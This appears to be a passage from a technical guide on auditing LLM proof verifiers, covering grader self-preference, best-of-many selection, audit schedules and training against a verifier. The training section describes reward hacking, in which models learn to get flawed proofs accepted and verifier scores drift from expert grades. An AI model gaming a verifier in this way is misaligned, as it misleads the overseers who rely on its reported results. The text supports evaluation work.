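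The share of correct proofs can vary widely between models, even within one field. On *QEDBench*'s 19 graph theory problems, experts passed 89.5% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 15.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A judge with GPT-5.2 Pro's overall error rates would be wrong about roughly 5% of the proofs it accepted from Gemini and 69% of those it accepted from Claude.

In practice, the error rates would probably change too, because some flaws are easier to detect than others and each model makes a different mix of them. Ma and colleagues compared three graders' scores with experts' scores on proofs by three models. All the graders had reference solutions and marking schemes. The table shows how far, on average, each grader's scores were above or below the experts', in points out of 7.

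| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini-2.5-Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were most generous to their own proofs, which suggests self-preference. Part of the difference probably comes from the proofs themselves, because all three graders were more generous to Gemini's proofs than to o3's, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Presentation may also contribute, since in *QEDBench*, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

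Sets of harder problems can also differ from easier ones in other ways. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tests judges on two sets of proofs. One has easier problems and more correct proofs, while the other has harder problems and few correct proofs, which stronger models wrote. A judge's error rates could easily differ between the sets, and comparing them would not show which of these differences was responsible. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning made a judge better at assessing proofs but no more precise on problems with a final answer. It suggests that the judge had mostly learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications.

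Reference solutions matter most for grading poor attempts, and open problems don't have them. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, Ma and colleagues' o3 grader overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points.

Reusing error rates is especially risky when comparing models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, using Mistral Large as one of the judges. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

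In mathematics, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models. Applying the same correction to both still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two were practically tied. Finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that a team can use the same rates for both models.

If the team knows which features matter, it can measure error rates separately for each field and each proof-writing model, correct within each group, and weight the results by each group's share in the later use. Lee and colleagues suggest this for features such as length. This method works when the mixture of familiar groups changes, but experts still have to grade proofs from any new proof-writing model.

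### Picking the best of many attempts

Many systems write several proofs for a problem and keep one that the verifier accepts. On a problem the model can't solve, every attempt is flawed, and each one is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. A verifier with a 5% false-acceptance rate accepts at least one of 64 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup> ≈ 96%.

Suppose a model always solves 20 of 100 problems and never solves the other 80, and the verifier accepts 5% of flawed proofs and rejects 20% of valid ones. With one attempt per problem, the verifier accepts about 16 valid proofs and 4 flawed ones, so 20% of the problems that appear solved are not. With 64 attempts per problem, it accepts at least one proof for all 20 solvable problems and for about 77 of the others, so the share rises to 79%.

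Real attempts at a problem often share mistakes, which lowers the 96% probability. If the verifier accepted every attempt at 5% of the unsolvable problems and no attempts at the rest, the probability would be only 5%. The false-acceptance rate for single proofs isn't enough to determine where between 5% and 96% a system falls. Keeping the probability below 5% with independent attempts would require a false-acceptance rate of about 0.08%. To demonstrate a rate that low, experts would have to grade about 3,700 flawed proofs, and the verifier would have to accept none of them. It is much cheaper to run the whole system, including the selection, and have experts grade the one proof it returns for each problem.

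Ma and colleagues did something similar with ProofGrader, which takes the median score from five runs of o3, given a reference solution and marking scheme. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and three experts scored all 464. Each selector chose the proof it rated highest for each problem.

| Selector | Average expert score of the chosen proof, out of 7 |
|---|---|
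| Best proof according to the experts | 4.62 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.48 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the yes-or-no judge and the experts. Ma and colleagues attribute the judge's poor result to its inability to rank the proofs it passes. The marking scheme also helped, since o3 chose significantly worse proofs when it scored them from 0 to 7 without one. The experts' 4.62 may be slightly too high because the same grades were used to choose the proofs and to score them, and the highest of 16 grades is more likely than most to be generous.

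This experiment measured ranking, so ProofGrader's success doesn't contradict the 96% calculation. An average best score of 4.62 means that at least 10 of the 29 problems had no proof with full marks, but ProofGrader still had to choose a proof for each of those problems. A system that people rely on for correct proofs must be able to return nothing, and experts should check how often it returns a flawed proof instead.

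Generating more candidate proofs can also make selection worse. Ma and colleagues tested selectors that compare proofs in pairs, and some showed signs of choosing worse proofs as the number of candidates grew. A larger set is more likely to contain a flawed proof that the selector overrates.

### Training a model against the verifier

A verifier's false-acceptance rate can rise when its verdicts are used to train a model, because training changes which proofs the model writes. If the verifier accepts 5% of flawed proofs, about 3 of 64 attempts at a problem the model can't solve will earn a reward, and all 3 will be flawed. The model can learn from that problem only how to get flawed proofs accepted. On problems it can solve, valid proofs and wrongly accepted ones earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the valid ones.

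*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a verifier's scores diverging from a reference panel's during training on medical and science questions. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two verifiers, agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and gpt-oss-120b, the stronger, agreed on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off.

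Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. A better verifier clearly helped here, but the experiment can't show how large the effect would be for proofs.

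A synthetic task makes the gap easier to measure because the right answer is always known. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model must replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule. A final answer is correct only if every replacement is right, but the verifier that supplies the reward checks only the last one. It never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward to one with only the last replacement right. Researchers can therefore track reward and correctness separately throughout training.

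Checking whether a proof verifier's scores stay accurate as a model trains requires expert grades, and no published experiment appears to compare the grades with the scores at several points in training. In DeepSeekMath-V2, experts graded the final model's competition proofs, which doesn't show whether or when their grades diverged from the verifier's scores. A developer could save a model's proofs of the same new problems at several stages of training, mix them together and have experts grade them without knowing the stage. Grading all the proofs at the end also prevents a gradual change in the experts' strictness from looking like a change in the model.

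### When and how to measure again

A team should measure the error rates again whenever the verifier, the proofs or the selection changes.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New verifier model, prompt, tools or voting rule | Run the new verifier on existing expert-labelled proofs, then grade a fresh sample |
| New proof-writing model or further training | Grade a fresh sample of that model's proofs |
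| New field, harder problems or no reference solutions | Grade a fresh sample from the new group and report it separately |
| More attempts per problem | Grade the proofs the system finally selects |
| A clear change in the share of claims accepted | Grade a fresh sample of acceptances and rejections |

Researchers can reuse existing labels to check whether a new verifier is better or worse on old proofs without using more expert time, but this doesn't measure how well it does on new proofs.

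Regular audits are also necessary when nothing seems to have changed, because the acceptance rate can stay the same while many more of the accepted claims are flawed. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 52% of claims when 60% are valid. If only 30% of claims were valid and the false-acceptance rate rose to 40%, it would still accept 52%, but the share of accepted claims that are flawed would rise from 8% to 54%.

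For each audit, the team draws a random sample of the claims that the verifier has accepted since the previous audit, with at most one claim per problem. The team uses this sample to measure the false discovery rate for problems with an accepted claim. As in the first measurement, the other two rates also require a sample of rejected claims. The experts again grade blind under the same written rules. Regrading a few proofs from the previous audit would show whether the experts have become stricter.

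Small audits can miss large changes. Two audits need about 140 accepted claims each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false discovery rate from 5% to 15%. Frequent audits also produce false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 12 independent tests of an unchanged verifier have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The team can check an apparent rise with a second random sample before acting on it.

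The labels from an audit must not be used to train the verifier, as Kong and colleagues kept their test proofs separate. Labels can also influence a verifier indirectly, for example when a developer rewrites the prompt after reading the errors, or chooses the version with the best audit score.

The safest arrangement is to store audit labels where the developers can't see them and release only the summary rates. The team should set aside whole problems rather than individual proofs, because a verifier trained on one proof of a problem may be better at judging other proofs of it. When a new audit is complete, the team can give the old labels to the developers for training, after which it no longer uses them to measure error rates.
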